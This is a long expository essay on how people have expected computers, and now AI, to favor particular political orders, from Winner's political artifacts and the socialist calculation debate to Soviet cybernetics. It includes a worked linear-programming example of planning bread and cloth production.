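# Expectations that computers would favor a political order, from Soviet planning to AI

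## How a machine could favor a political order

Since the 1950s, people with opposing politics have expected computers to bring about the society they wanted or the one they feared. Many socialists hoped that computers would make central planning work. Many libertarians hoped that computers would put private life and private money out of the state's reach. Others expected government by experts, a revival of democracy, or a dictatorship able to watch everyone. Each of these forecasts concerns a political order, a lasting arrangement of who makes decisions, who owns property and who can compel others.

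The forecasts differ widely, but they share a four-part form: a property of the machine, such as its speed at calculation or the ease of copying what it stores; a way that property is supposed to change who holds power; the conditions required for that change; and the political order that is supposed to result. Forecasters often state only the property and the resulting order, which makes their forecasts hard to test.

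The mechanical tomato harvester shows all four parts more plainly than a computer does. University of California researchers developed it from the late 1940s, and the political theorist Langdon Winner described it in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The property was its size and its price of more than $50,000. The route was the cost of picking, since the harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking but only very large growers could use one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from roughly four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated thirty-two thousand jobs. The resulting order was local, an industry controlled by a few large owners.

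This outcome depended on conditions that are easy to overlook because they were met. One was that each grower had to buy a machine alone. If twenty small farms could have shared one, or if the university had funded a cheaper model, the same basic invention might have left more of them in business.

### Effect on power and expressed values

Winner described the tomato harvester's effect on power. A machine has this kind of effect when its use makes some people or institutions stronger and others weaker, whatever the machine says. This is different from an AI system's expressed values, which are the moral and political judgments that show in what it says, recommends or refuses. For example, a chatbot expresses values if it declines to write propaganda for a dictator, or describes one party's tax plan more warmly than another's.

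The politics a chatbot expresses can be the opposite of the politics it is used to support. A secret police force could use a chatbot that praises civil liberties to sort through millions of intercepted letters. A citizen could organize a protest with the help of a chatbot that has an authoritarian tone, running it on a laptop beyond any government's control.

Before language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text), almost every political claim about computers concerned their effect on power, because a payroll program or a network cable does not answer questions about justice. Programs that ranked outcomes did reflect somebody's judgment of what counted, but few people encountered that judgment in conversation. People still make claims about power. When the investor Peter Thiel said that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist, he was talking about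 who gains power from each technology, so a chatbot's answer about Karl Marx would not be evidence for or against his claim.

### Winner's two kinds of political technology

Winner wrote his essay against advice then common among social scientists, that what matters is the social and economic system around a technology and never the technology itself. He agreed with much of this advice, which guards against the naive idea that technology develops by its own logic and then molds society to fit. Taken literally, though, it means that technical things do not matter at all, and Winner thought some plainly do. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, so his argument does not require machines to have beliefs.

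Some technologies are political because their design or arrangement settles a dispute in a particular place. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company gave them up after three years. By then McCormick had achieved his purpose of destroying the union, because unskilled men could run the machines and he could do without the skilled molders who had organized it.

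Some designs have political effects that nobody intended. Two researchers who studied the tomato harvester concluded that its developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. The designers of buses, buildings and sidewalks shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. In all these cases, somebody could have chosen a different design with different consequences. Winner's example closest to computing came from the historian David Noble, who compared two ways of automating machine tools. Their electronic and mechanical parts were similar, but the choice between them affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor. Winner added that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, and very little once they have spent the money, installed the equipment and formed habits.

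A stronger claim is that some technologies leave no such choice, and that whoever adopts them also adopts a form of authority. Friedrich Engels argued this against the anarchists in 1872. Even if a revolution dethroned the capitalists and the workers owned the cotton mill, he wrote, the steam engine would still determine the hours, the operations would still have to follow one another, and somebody would still have to give orders. Marx, in *Capital*, expected machinery to do away with the division of labor that tied each worker for life to a single task. He and Engels thus drew nearly opposite conclusions about authority from the same kind of factory. Later arguments about computers repeat this pattern many times.

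Winner separated two versions of the claim. In the stronger one, a technology *requires* certain social relations to work. His clearest case was the atom bomb, which needs a strict, closed chain of command under any government. In the weaker one, a technology is *strongly compatible* with certain relations but doesn't require them. Advocates of solar power said small panels were compatible with local democracy in this way. Winner also asked whether these relations lie inside the technical system or outside it. Engels was writing about life inside the mill and treated the government of society as a separate matter. The bomb's chain of command does not by itself turn a country into a dictatorship, though democracies have to work to keep its habits from spreading. Likewise, a computer network may need a central office to operate it, but the claim that this office will come to govern the country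 goes further.

Winner used "requires" to mean practical necessity, which depends on what people are prepared to count as working properly. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Winner did not settle whether large-scale industry can do without a strict hierarchy, as defenders of workplace democracy argued by pointing to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Swedish car factories.

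### The dispute over Robert Moses's bridges

The essay's best-known example is a set of low overpasses rather than a machine. Robert Moses directed the building of many of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways built so low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, that twelve-foot buses could not get under them. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, would then have trouble reaching Jones Beach, his celebrated public park. Winner's source was Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*.

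The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found little evidence for the story. Caro's account of the motive rested on conversations with two people. Sidney Shapiro was an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman was a regional planner who had measured a bridge or two himself, decades after they were built, and guessed why they were low. A stronger objection is that parkways across the United States already barred buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, so the low bridges kept out vehicles that were already banned. Joerges knew of just one exception, near Washington. Ordinary roads and a railway also crossed Long Island, and American engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a great deal for little purpose.

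Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted the story until he took measurements. He compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and came to believe Shapiro, according to a Washington Post fact-check quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*. The Southern State clearances were usually a foot or more lower, according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson still rejects the story, because the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design attributed their height to cost. Another historian, Peter Shulman, doubts that the extra foot mattered. A modern bus is about 118 inches tall, and he thinks even the roomiest parkway in Campanella's comparison, with a clearance of about 123 inches,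 was too tight for a bus to use safely.

Campanella's figures make it more likely that somebody wanted those bridges unusually low, but they do not show that the bridges kept anyone from the beach, since the ban on buses would have done that anyway. The sociologist Bruno Latour (2022) accepts that Moses meant to exclude trucks, but he dismisses the claim about Black bus passengers as ideology and warns that a designer's intention is hard to infer from a design.

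Joerges understated the importance of shape when he concluded that the power of built things lies in the rules about who may use them and only rarely in their shape. A legislature can repeal a ban on buses in an afternoon, while raising two hundred bridges takes years and a great deal of money. A structure can keep a rule in force long after its makers have died, which was a large part of Winner's point.

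Winner's argument also rests on other examples. Joerges called the bridges the only immediately plausible case Winner gave of someone building a social aim into an object. McCormick bought his molding machines and did not design them, so perhaps they fall outside that description, but he is on record as wanting to "weed out the bad element among the men." The example of the harvester does not depend on anyone's motives. *The whale and the reactor* (2020) repeated the bridge story without answering Joerges and moved the bridges to the Long Island Expressway, a different road. Winner added that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can prompt people to look for political artifacts elsewhere. Using a doubtful example this way is fair as long as nobody counts it as evidence.

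### Technological determinism in strong and weak forms

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties largely determine its social and political results. In its strong form, adopting the machine is enough to produce the political order, whoever governs and whatever they intend. In its weak form, the machine makes some arrangements cheaper or easier to maintain than others, and therefore more likely, but law, money and political struggle still decide a great deal. The opposite view, social determinism, holds that society shapes technology and its results. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat the two views as ends of a continuum. This fits the arguments about computers well, because few of the people who make them take either extreme position.

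Scholars mostly use "determinism" as a criticism, and prefer to study how social groups shape technologies. But the historian G. Pascal Zachary points out in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that politicians and engineers still describe AI as an outside force to which people can only adapt. One of his examples is a 2025 video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the technology companies. Zachary wants scholars to take the constraints that technologies impose more seriously, and suggests they start by returning to Winner.

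Another argument for determinism relies on competition and does not assume that machines have a will of their own. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition pushes people to adopt new technology. He was answering an old objection to determinism, that technology gives people options but forces nobody to take them. If one group gains an advantage by adopting a machine, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. On this account, competing states may be unable to refuse a technology that a single town could turn down for good. The argument applies only when the machine gives a real advantage over rivals, so it doesn't cover technology that pleases its users without making them richer or stronger.

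### What would count as evidence

Winner asked whether a machine repeatedly appears alongside a form of authority because of properties of the machine that are hard to change, or because a ruling group imposed the pattern for its own purposes. Evidence from a single country can rarely settle the question. If a dictatorship installs computers and stays a dictatorship, the dictator is as good an explanation as the computers.

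A better test compares different regimes that adopt the same machine. If both democracies and autocracies become more centralized after adopting it, and similar countries without it do not, the machine probably favors central control. If instead the autocracies tighten their control and the democracies become more open, the machine strengthens whoever already holds it but favors no particular political order. The atom bomb does well on a narrow version of this test, since very different kinds of governments have all kept it under tight command.

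Such comparisons can mislead because governments choose their machines, and one that already intends to watch its citizens will be among the first to buy cameras. How repression changes after a government adopts cameras is therefore better evidence than the correlation between the two. Two countries may also set up the same equipment so differently that they are effectively using different machines.

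The other test is whether somebody wrote down a prediction before the result was known. Otherwise, people can make almost any outcome fit. As Joerges recounts, the sociologist Steve Woolgar complained that stories like the one about the bridges present a technology's effect as settled when that is the point in dispute. The long record of enthusiasm for new technologies is another reason for caution. Winner listed the factory system, the automobile, the telephone, radio, television, the space program and nuclear power among the things that boosters had once hailed as forces for democracy or liberation.

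Alarmed predictions should be tested the same way. In 1977 the environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote that more nuclear power "must lead society toward authoritarianism." He published this claim early enough to test it against later events, and in its strong form it has failed, since France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants and has remained a democracy. A weaker claim, that guarding nuclear fuel erodes civil liberties, could still be true. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which liberties would be eroded, by how much, and compared with which countries.

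### The episodes in order

- **From the 1950s:** Socialist economists look to computers to calculate a plan that could replace market prices.
- **From the late 1950s:** Soviet computer scientists propose a national network for managing the planned economy.
- **1960s:** American forecasters and analysts expect computing to put government on an expert footing.
- **1971–1973:** Chile's socialist government works on Project Cybersyn, a system for steering state-owned industry by feedback.
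- **1970s–1990s:** Enthusiasts expect personal computers, and then open networks, to free individuals from large institutions.
- **From the 1980s:** Cryptographers and libertarians look to encryption, and later to digital money, to limit the state.
- **From the 2010s:** Writers and investors argue over whether AI favors central power.
- **2020s:** Language models bring expressed values into the dispute, along with the question of who should choose them.

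## Planning by calculation: can a computer replace the market?

People expected computers to make socialism work because computers are fast at arithmetic. In a market economy, a factory manager can learn from prices whether steel has become scarcer than aluminum. Planners who abolish the market have to work this out themselves, which for a whole country takes an enormous number of calculations. If a machine could do them, the state could own the factories and still run them efficiently. Socialists and their critics were arguing over whether such calculations were possible decades before anyone had a suitable machine. Economists call this argument the socialist calculation debate.

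### From Mises to Lange's computer

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarizes his argument that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods have no genuine market prices, so a central planner cannot allocate them efficiently. Suppose a ministry could build a dam with a lot of concrete and few workers, or with less concrete and many more workers. A private builder would compare the two costs in money. If the state owns every cement works and never sells the product, concrete has no price, so the ministry cannot compare tons of concrete with hours of work.

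The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for every good, then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus. Lange was also replying to Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who thought that economists could describe a socialist economy with simultaneous equations but that nobody could solve thousands of them in practice.

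In 1945 Hayek made a different objection, now known as the knowledge problem. The facts a planner needs are scattered, local and changing, and often nobody has written them down. He wrote that such facts are never "given" to a single mind for the whole society. One of his examples was the shipper who knows which vehicles are about to travel empty or half full. The shipper can act on this by quoting a lower price, without reporting anything to a central office.

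Lange returned to the subject in a 1967 essay, "The Computer and the Market." His answer to Hayek and Robbins was now "so what's the trouble?", since an electronic computer would solve their equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old, slow kind of computer that raises and lowers prices until they settle, though they sometimes overshoot and may never settle. Each price change also enriches some people and impoverishes others, causing social problems that a calculation inside a machine would avoid.

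Even so, Lange granted that planners would still need the market for economic processes that were too complex for the most powerful computer, or that would need one too expensive to build. Socialist countries also already sold most consumer goods through markets, so he saw no use in a second accounting system for them. A computer could forecast sales, but actual sales would have to confirm the forecast. He thought the computer's most important job was planning long-term investment, which the market had never been able to do because current prices reflect current conditions, and a large investment changes them.

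Computers answered the 1930s objection that planners could not solve all the equations needed to run an economy. But Lange's computer could solve them only after somebody had supplied the numbers, and Hayek had argued in 1945 that nobody could supply them.

### Linear programming with bread and cloth

The mathematics that Lange had in mind for investment came from the Soviet Union. The plywood industry had asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich for help scheduling its machines, and in 1939 he published the method now called linear programming. It finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits can be written as weighted sums of the quantities being planned. Mathematicians in the West later reinvented it.

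A very small economy is enough to show how it works. The economy produces x units of bread and y units of cloth. A unit of bread takes one hour of labor and three hours of machine time. A unit of cloth takes two hours of labor and one hour of machine time. With 100 hours of labor and 150 hours of machine time available, every possible plan has to stay within two limits:

- **Labor:** x + 2y ≤ 100
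- **Machine time:** 3x + y ≤ 150

The planners also need an objective function, the quantity the plan should maximize. If they give bread and cloth a weight of 1 each, this quantity is x + y. If a linear program has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner where limits meet. This problem has only four corners: no production, 50 bread alone, 50 cloth alone, and the mixture x = 40, y = 30. The mixture has the highest total, 70, and uses all the labor and machine time.

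The calculation also yields a shadow price for each scarce resource, which is how much the best result would improve with one more unit of it. With 101 hours of labor instead of 100, the best plan would be 39.8 bread and 30.6 cloth, for a total of 70.4 instead of 70, so the shadow price of labor is 0.4. The shadow price of machine time, calculated the same way, is 0.2. These numbers let planners compare an hour of labor with an hour on a machine even though nobody has bought or sold either, which partly answers Mises.

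Managers could use shadow prices to run their own part of the plan without seeing the whole plan. At these prices, the inputs for a unit of bread cost 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, which equals its weight, and the inputs for a unit of cloth also cost 1. Suppose a unit of soap needs one hour of each resource and has a weight of 0.5. Its inputs would cost 0.6, so a manager who avoids losses would not make it, which is also the right choice for the economy.

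In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) proves a general version of this result for an economy in which AI does all the production and management. A plan meets his optimality condition exactly when shadow prices exist at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. He concludes that central optimization is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents, and he finds it ironic that a Soviet economist provided the argument for decentralization.

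The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than that. It describes the prices at the best plan but, as McAllester acknowledges, gives no procedure for reaching them. A state board could compute those prices and order its managers to break even, which is close to what Lange proposed in the 1930s. So the result supports letting managers make local decisions, but it doesn't show who should own the firms.

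### Who supplies the weights

Now suppose the planners decide that a unit of cloth counts three times as much as a unit of bread. The best plan becomes x = 0, y = 50, with no bread. The shadow price of labor rises to 1.5, and that of machine time falls to zero because 100 machine hours now go unused. Even a small change in the weight on cloth can change the plan abruptly. The economy still makes 40 units of bread when the weight is 1.9, but none when it is 2.1. The computer can find the best plan for any given weights, but somebody has to supply them.

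The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the difficulty of choosing goals one of his main objections to optimal planning in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists. Kantorovich had avoided the difficulty by assuming a "given assortment," a fixed ratio such as three diapers for every towel, and maximizing output at that ratio, but somebody still has to choose the ratio. A company can rank its options by profit, but planners who set all the prices also determine what counts as profit, so they cannot use it to choose their goals.

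Voting would not easily settle the matter either. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, such as more housing and fewer cars, but officials would then have to fill in millions of details, each requiring another choice about whose wants matter more. A dictator would have the same trouble, since no one has real preferences over every type of ball bearing. (Some writers now hope that an AI trained on many people's preferences could supply the missing weights.) Shalizi had no proof that the problem is insoluble, but he expected that, without a solution, officials would make these choices through the bargaining and favoritism that Spufford portrays.

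Markets also have weights, because they respond only to demand backed by money. A rich person's whim can therefore count for more than a poor person's hunger. Shalizi objected strongly to this and wanted incomes to be much more equal. McAllester, who takes his weights from the prices consumers pay, raises the same problem and sets it aside.

### How long the calculation takes

Shalizi's other main objection was about time. The time needed to solve a linear program depends on the number of variables n, the number of limits m, and the error ε that the planners will accept. For the best general methods he knew of, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

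(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If m grows in step with n, the product of the first two factors grows like n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the running time depends on the tolerated error only through its logarithm. Raising that error from one part in a million to one part in a thousand only halves the time.

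The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables. Solving time grows faster than the number of variables, so it rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

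Shalizi considered several ways to reduce the computation. Computing only the prices and leaving the quantities to managers would not help, since the best known methods take just as long for prices as for the full plan. Splitting the economy into independent parts would help a great deal, but the parts are not independent because every industry uses labor, which is scarce. If planners ignored these links, each part would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between parts would resemble those in a market.

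His estimate of a thousand years is very pessimistic, because it uses a worst-case guarantee to predict how the running time would grow, and the software he cited was already doing far better than the worst case. Taken as a literal count, the formula gives more than 10^24 steps for 12 million variables, which would take a desktop computer over a million years at a hundred billion steps a second. The software took minutes, mostly because practical problems have a helpful structure in which each limit involves only a few variables.

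Solvers have also improved since 2012. Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed in 2019 that a general linear program can be solved in time that grows only as about n^2.37. At that rate Shalizi's one second becomes about five months, although the algorithm is not practical at this size. In 2021, Google researchers described PDLP, a solver that replaces the most time-consuming matrix operations with simple multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly. Solvers of this type have handled problems with billions of nonzero coefficients. LinkedIn engineers introduced ECLIPSE in 2020 for even larger web problems, with billions to trillions of variables, such as choosing which items to show to which users. But those problems are easier to divide than a national economy, because they nearly split into a separate small problem for each user.

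Progress on linear programs also does not address increasing returns. A scheduled flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with one passenger as with a hundred, so a planner cannot run a tenth of a flight at a tenth of the cost. Fixed costs like this are common, and they violate the assumptions of linear programming. No general method solves such problems quickly in every case. Fixed costs are also a problem for defenders of markets, because the standard proofs that markets are efficient rely on the same assumptions.

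Shalizi described all this as a matter of scale, not of principle. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It treats economic calculation as the problem of deciding, for any economy that its axioms allow and a given policy goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. It proves that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. But a planner deals with only one economy, and the bread and cloth problem shows that some cases are easy.

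### Cockshott and Cottrell's shortcut

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell were the best-known defenders of computer planning in these years. Readers of Shalizi's essay objected that Cockshott had already shown the calculation to be feasible. The method relies on each product needing only a few others as direct inputs, even in an economy with millions of products. If each needs k direct inputs on average, the time to calculate a plan for n products to within an error of ε grows like kn log(1/ε), so planning for a thousand times as many products takes only about a thousand times as long.

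The method starts from a list of goods people are to receive. It adds up the flour, yarn and electricity needed to make them, then the inputs needed to make those, and so on until the additions become too small to matter.

*The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012) replies that Cockshott's method solves a different problem. Given a plan for 40 units of bread and 30 of cloth, the method would correctly calculate that the plan needs 100 hours of labor and 150 hours of machine time, but it would not find that 40 and 30 are the best quantities. It also assumes a single fixed recipe for each product, while Kantorovich developed his mathematics because real factories can make the same thing in several ways. The most efficient way depends on how scarce each input is, which depends on the rest of the plan.

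Shalizi was right about this, and it matters for later claims too, because people often present fast sparse calculations as proof that planning is feasible. He acknowledged that some of Cockshott's later papers stated the optimization problem properly, though they did not examine how long it takes to solve. Cockshott's 2019 article on the feasibility of computerized planning includes a procedure that moves resources step by step toward products that are falling short of their targets. This procedure chooses among plans but does not guarantee finding the best one, and somebody still has to set the targets.

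### False reports and missing knowledge

Even with unlimited computing power, a plan would be only as good as the figures behind it, and the people who supply those figures often have reasons to falsify them. In the bread and cloth economy, suppose the machine shop wants an easy year and reports 120 available hours when it has 150. The computer then recommends 28 bread and 36 cloth, for a total of 64 units. This is the best plan for the reported figures, but it leaves 30 machine hours unused and yields six fewer units than the economy could produce.

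Planners can allow for honest mistakes, since random errors tend to cancel out and some optimization methods handle uncertain data. As Shalizi pointed out, no good mathematical method exists for dealing with people who lie. Planners can audit reports and penalize lying, but then the plan's accuracy depends on the auditors.

Hayek's knowledge problem remains even if everybody is honest. A farmer may know that one corner of a field drains badly but never have thought to record it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection to central planning in two ways, by turning unwritten know-how into transferable data and by letting one office process much more of it. In their model, a company's headquarters and two local managers bargain over who should own the equipment. If the managers' local knowledge cannot be transferred, the company does better when they own their equipment, because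 ownership gives them a reason to invest effort. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is sure to do better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort and α is the share of that value the manager could realize alone.

Their cases include Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough, and Walmart, which linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. These cases are good evidence that computers can move decisions from a store to a head office. But both companies bought their supplies at market prices and could measure success by profit, while a planner who replaced the whole market would have no market prices or profit to use.

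### The revival of planning with AI

In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades. With access to all kinds of data, he said, "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market." He compared the data to an X-ray machine for the world economy, according to the translation in Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?*. The article uses Mises's original argument to reply that Alibaba's data record past deals between owners who were free to refuse, and that those deals and their prices would stop if the state owned everything.

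Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, wrote in August 2026 that AI could serve the socialist planned economy that was "never remotely realistic — until now." INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reproduces the extract. He thinks AI might not only speed up calculation but also predict what people want, and what they can produce at what cost, better than market prices could ever summarize it.

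*No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a scornful blog post by Streetwise Professor, replies that AI would learn people's wants and costs from market transactions, which would stop once AI made the decisions. This is a serious problem for a planner who abolishes markets entirely, but less so for one who keeps shops and lets people choose what to buy, as Lange proposed, because sales would still reveal a good deal about what consumers want. The problem is harder for machinery and materials, which is where Mises began his argument.

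Streetwise Professor also gives an example that supports both sides. In parts of the United States, a central operator runs the electricity market. Power companies submit offers, buyers submit bids, and the operator uses a computer program to choose which plants should run, by location and sometimes for periods as short as five minutes. The program can handle yes-or-no choices as well as quantities. So central optimization works in a large and complicated industry. However, the operator gets its figures from companies that stand to gain or lose money by them, and everyone involved has already agreed on what the product is.

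Some critics focus more on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. The Dutch pension investor APG argues in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) that consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, and that demand became visible only after Apple had made one. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes a similar point about the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. AI companies are also divided. Thinking Machines, an AI developer, cited Hayek in July 2026 to argue that collecting knowledge for one centralized intelligence would have the same problem as central planning. DBx (2026) quoted the company approvingly on the blog Cafe Hayek.

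This argument from discovery is stronger than the one from unwritten know-how. Cosmos Institute concedes that driving once looked impossible to automate and that self-driving cars now work well. Further progress of this kind would keep reducing the knowledge that only people on the spot have. But even the largest dataset includes no sales of a product that nobody has tried to sell. A planner could run experiments with AI, as APG accepts, but somebody would have to decide which ideas to fund and when to give up on them, and a single plan puts all those decisions in one place. A socialist economy with many independent public investors would avoid much of this objection, though it would look less like central planning.

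### A simulated contest between planner and market

In June 2026, Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero reported a computer simulation in which a planner beat two market designs (*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). Each simulated economy had 150 industries and ten regions. The planner used demand figures that were off by about 3 percent on average, worked out the inputs each industry would need, and gave essential goods priority. In the basic market, 140 firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices rose and fell. The other market also had smoother prices and more protection against shortages.

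A scoring function combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss score. Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the basic one. The planner also won in another hundred economies, and a search for conditions that would make it lose found none.

Fernández Salguero himself lists many ways in which the design favored the planner:

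- The planner used the full table of which industries supply which others, while the firms did not.
- In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all, and no firm could enter them.
- The planner had a rule protecting essential goods, which the scoring function rewarded, and the markets had no such rule.
- The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.
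- The scoring compared the planner's total output with what consumers wanted, although other industries would have used up part of that output.
- Four of the five types of economy in the final test had already appeared in the earlier runs.

In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, and the basic market left 78 percent. But the market had no producer in two-fifths of its industries, which alone could explain much of the gap, because such a market would do badly in any crisis. Running more economies from the same program cannot correct this, because every one of them has the same flaw.

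The test of false reporting has a similar weakness. Lying brought no advantage, and the audit caught 91 percent of the exaggerated reports, but the program assumed away most of the difficulty by giving the auditor a nearly accurate and incorruptible signal of each person's true needs. The simulation also solved a network of 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second, but this was the adding-up calculation that Shalizi had already called easy, and it involved no choice among plans. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not show that planning is superior, and he proposes a fairer test in which both sides face the same technology and firms can enter new industries.

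### Abundance in China and the argument among socialists

Some Chinese Marxist economists hope AI will bring about communism in a way that involves little calculation. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis describes their thinking in *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, a 2026 article in Pearls and Irritations. In Marxist theory, only human labor creates economic value. If robots reduce the labor needed to make goods to almost nothing in every industry at once, goods become so plentiful that their prices collapse, and society can distribute them according to need. These economists, a minority in their profession, believe China could push automation this far because its state can put long-term goals ahead of profit.

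The bread and cloth economy shows what this would require. If people wanted only 20 units of each, production would take 60 of the 100 hours of labor and 80 of the 150 machine hours. Both shadow prices would be zero, and nobody would have to choose between bread and cloth. Shalizi accepted that such a world is conceivable, and in it Cockshott's adding-up would be all the planning anyone needed. But every resource would have to be plentiful, including land and energy, which cheap labor alone does not guarantee. Varoufakis also asks whether the Chinese state would wither away or would instead produce a parasitic elite that used AI to enrich itself.

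China's government is not currently attempting the kind of planning Lange described. According to an article from Peking University, today's five-year plans differ in nature from those of the old command economy.

Western socialists have been debating what a plan should aim for. The economic historian Aaron Benanav has proposed a "multi-criterial economy," in which investment boards would apply other values to production alongside efficiency. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects that socialists, perhaps including Benanav, treat technology as a neutral set of tools that better institutions can simply take over. *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, also in The Ideas Letter, argues that people also discover new values in the course of production, while Benanav's firms can only choose among existing ones.

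Benanav's proposal improves on a plan with a single goal because the weights are chosen openly, but the boards must still decide how much efficiency to give up for cleaner air or better jobs. Morozov's criticism is more fundamental. Like APG in defending markets, he denies that a society knows what it wants before it starts producing. He developed this criticism in a lecture at the London School of Economics in October 2026. According to the summary in STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), he argued that the old debate was about whether markets or planners allocate resources more rationally, while defenders of the market had long since moved on to creativity and experimentation. A socialist who accepts this needs to explain who would be free to try new things and with whose resources, and no linear program can settle that.

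## The Soviet plan for a national computer network

The Soviet Union was the obvious place to try planning by computer because it had a planned economy and first-rate mathematicians, and had been building computers since about 1950. From 1959 its scientists proposed a series of national networks to carry economic data to the planners, but the government never built any of them.

### From pseudoscience to "machines of communism"

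The proposals grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organizations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the field with a book in 1948. A thermostat, for example, uses feedback when it measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Soviet reformers later described the whole economy as a feedback system.

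Soviet writers at first condemned cybernetics. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, an editor at the Literary Gazette, mocked the capitalists' dream of replacing workers and soldiers, who might refuse orders, with obedient robots. Agapov had not read Wiener's book and took what he knew from an issue of Time, according to the historian Slava Gerovitch in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). Other critics borrowed from Agapov, and libraries withdrew the book. A 1954 philosophical dictionary called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" that would turn the worker into an extension of the machine.

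Meanwhile the military was building computers in secret. Seven copies of one early machine, the Strela, worked on problems such as designing the hydrogen bomb. Engineers avoided suspicious words and wrote "storage" instead of "memory" so that nobody could accuse them of believing that machines think.

Stalin's death in 1953 made it possible to defend cybernetics publicly. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer who had found Wiener's book in a secret library the year before, wrote an article with two mathematicians, one of whom, Sergei Sobolev, worked on nuclear weapons. According to Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, party officials told them to prepare the ground with public lectures first. The article appeared in 1955 and reversed the old accusation by suggesting that foreign reactionaries might have spread the hostile view of cybernetics to slow down Soviet science. In October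 1961 the Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party's new program listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Newspapers began calling computers "machines of communism."

The reversal allowed researchers in fields that Stalin had suppressed to return to work under new names. Genetics became "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics." But the Party still decided what factories should make and who could see the figures. Peters argues that the early campaign had more to do with hostility to America than with cybernetics, and that officials under Leonid Brezhnev later absorbed the field into ordinary state control. In less than a decade, Soviet writers gave the same technology opposite political meanings, while the army used it throughout.

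### Kitov's shared network

Kitov was the first to propose a network. In 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging the government to use computers in running the economy, and he wrote again later that year. Military computers have to be ready for war but have less to do in peacetime, and his plan would use this spare capacity. According to Gerovitch's lecture *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, Kitov wanted an underground network of military computer centers that would work on economic problems until a war began.

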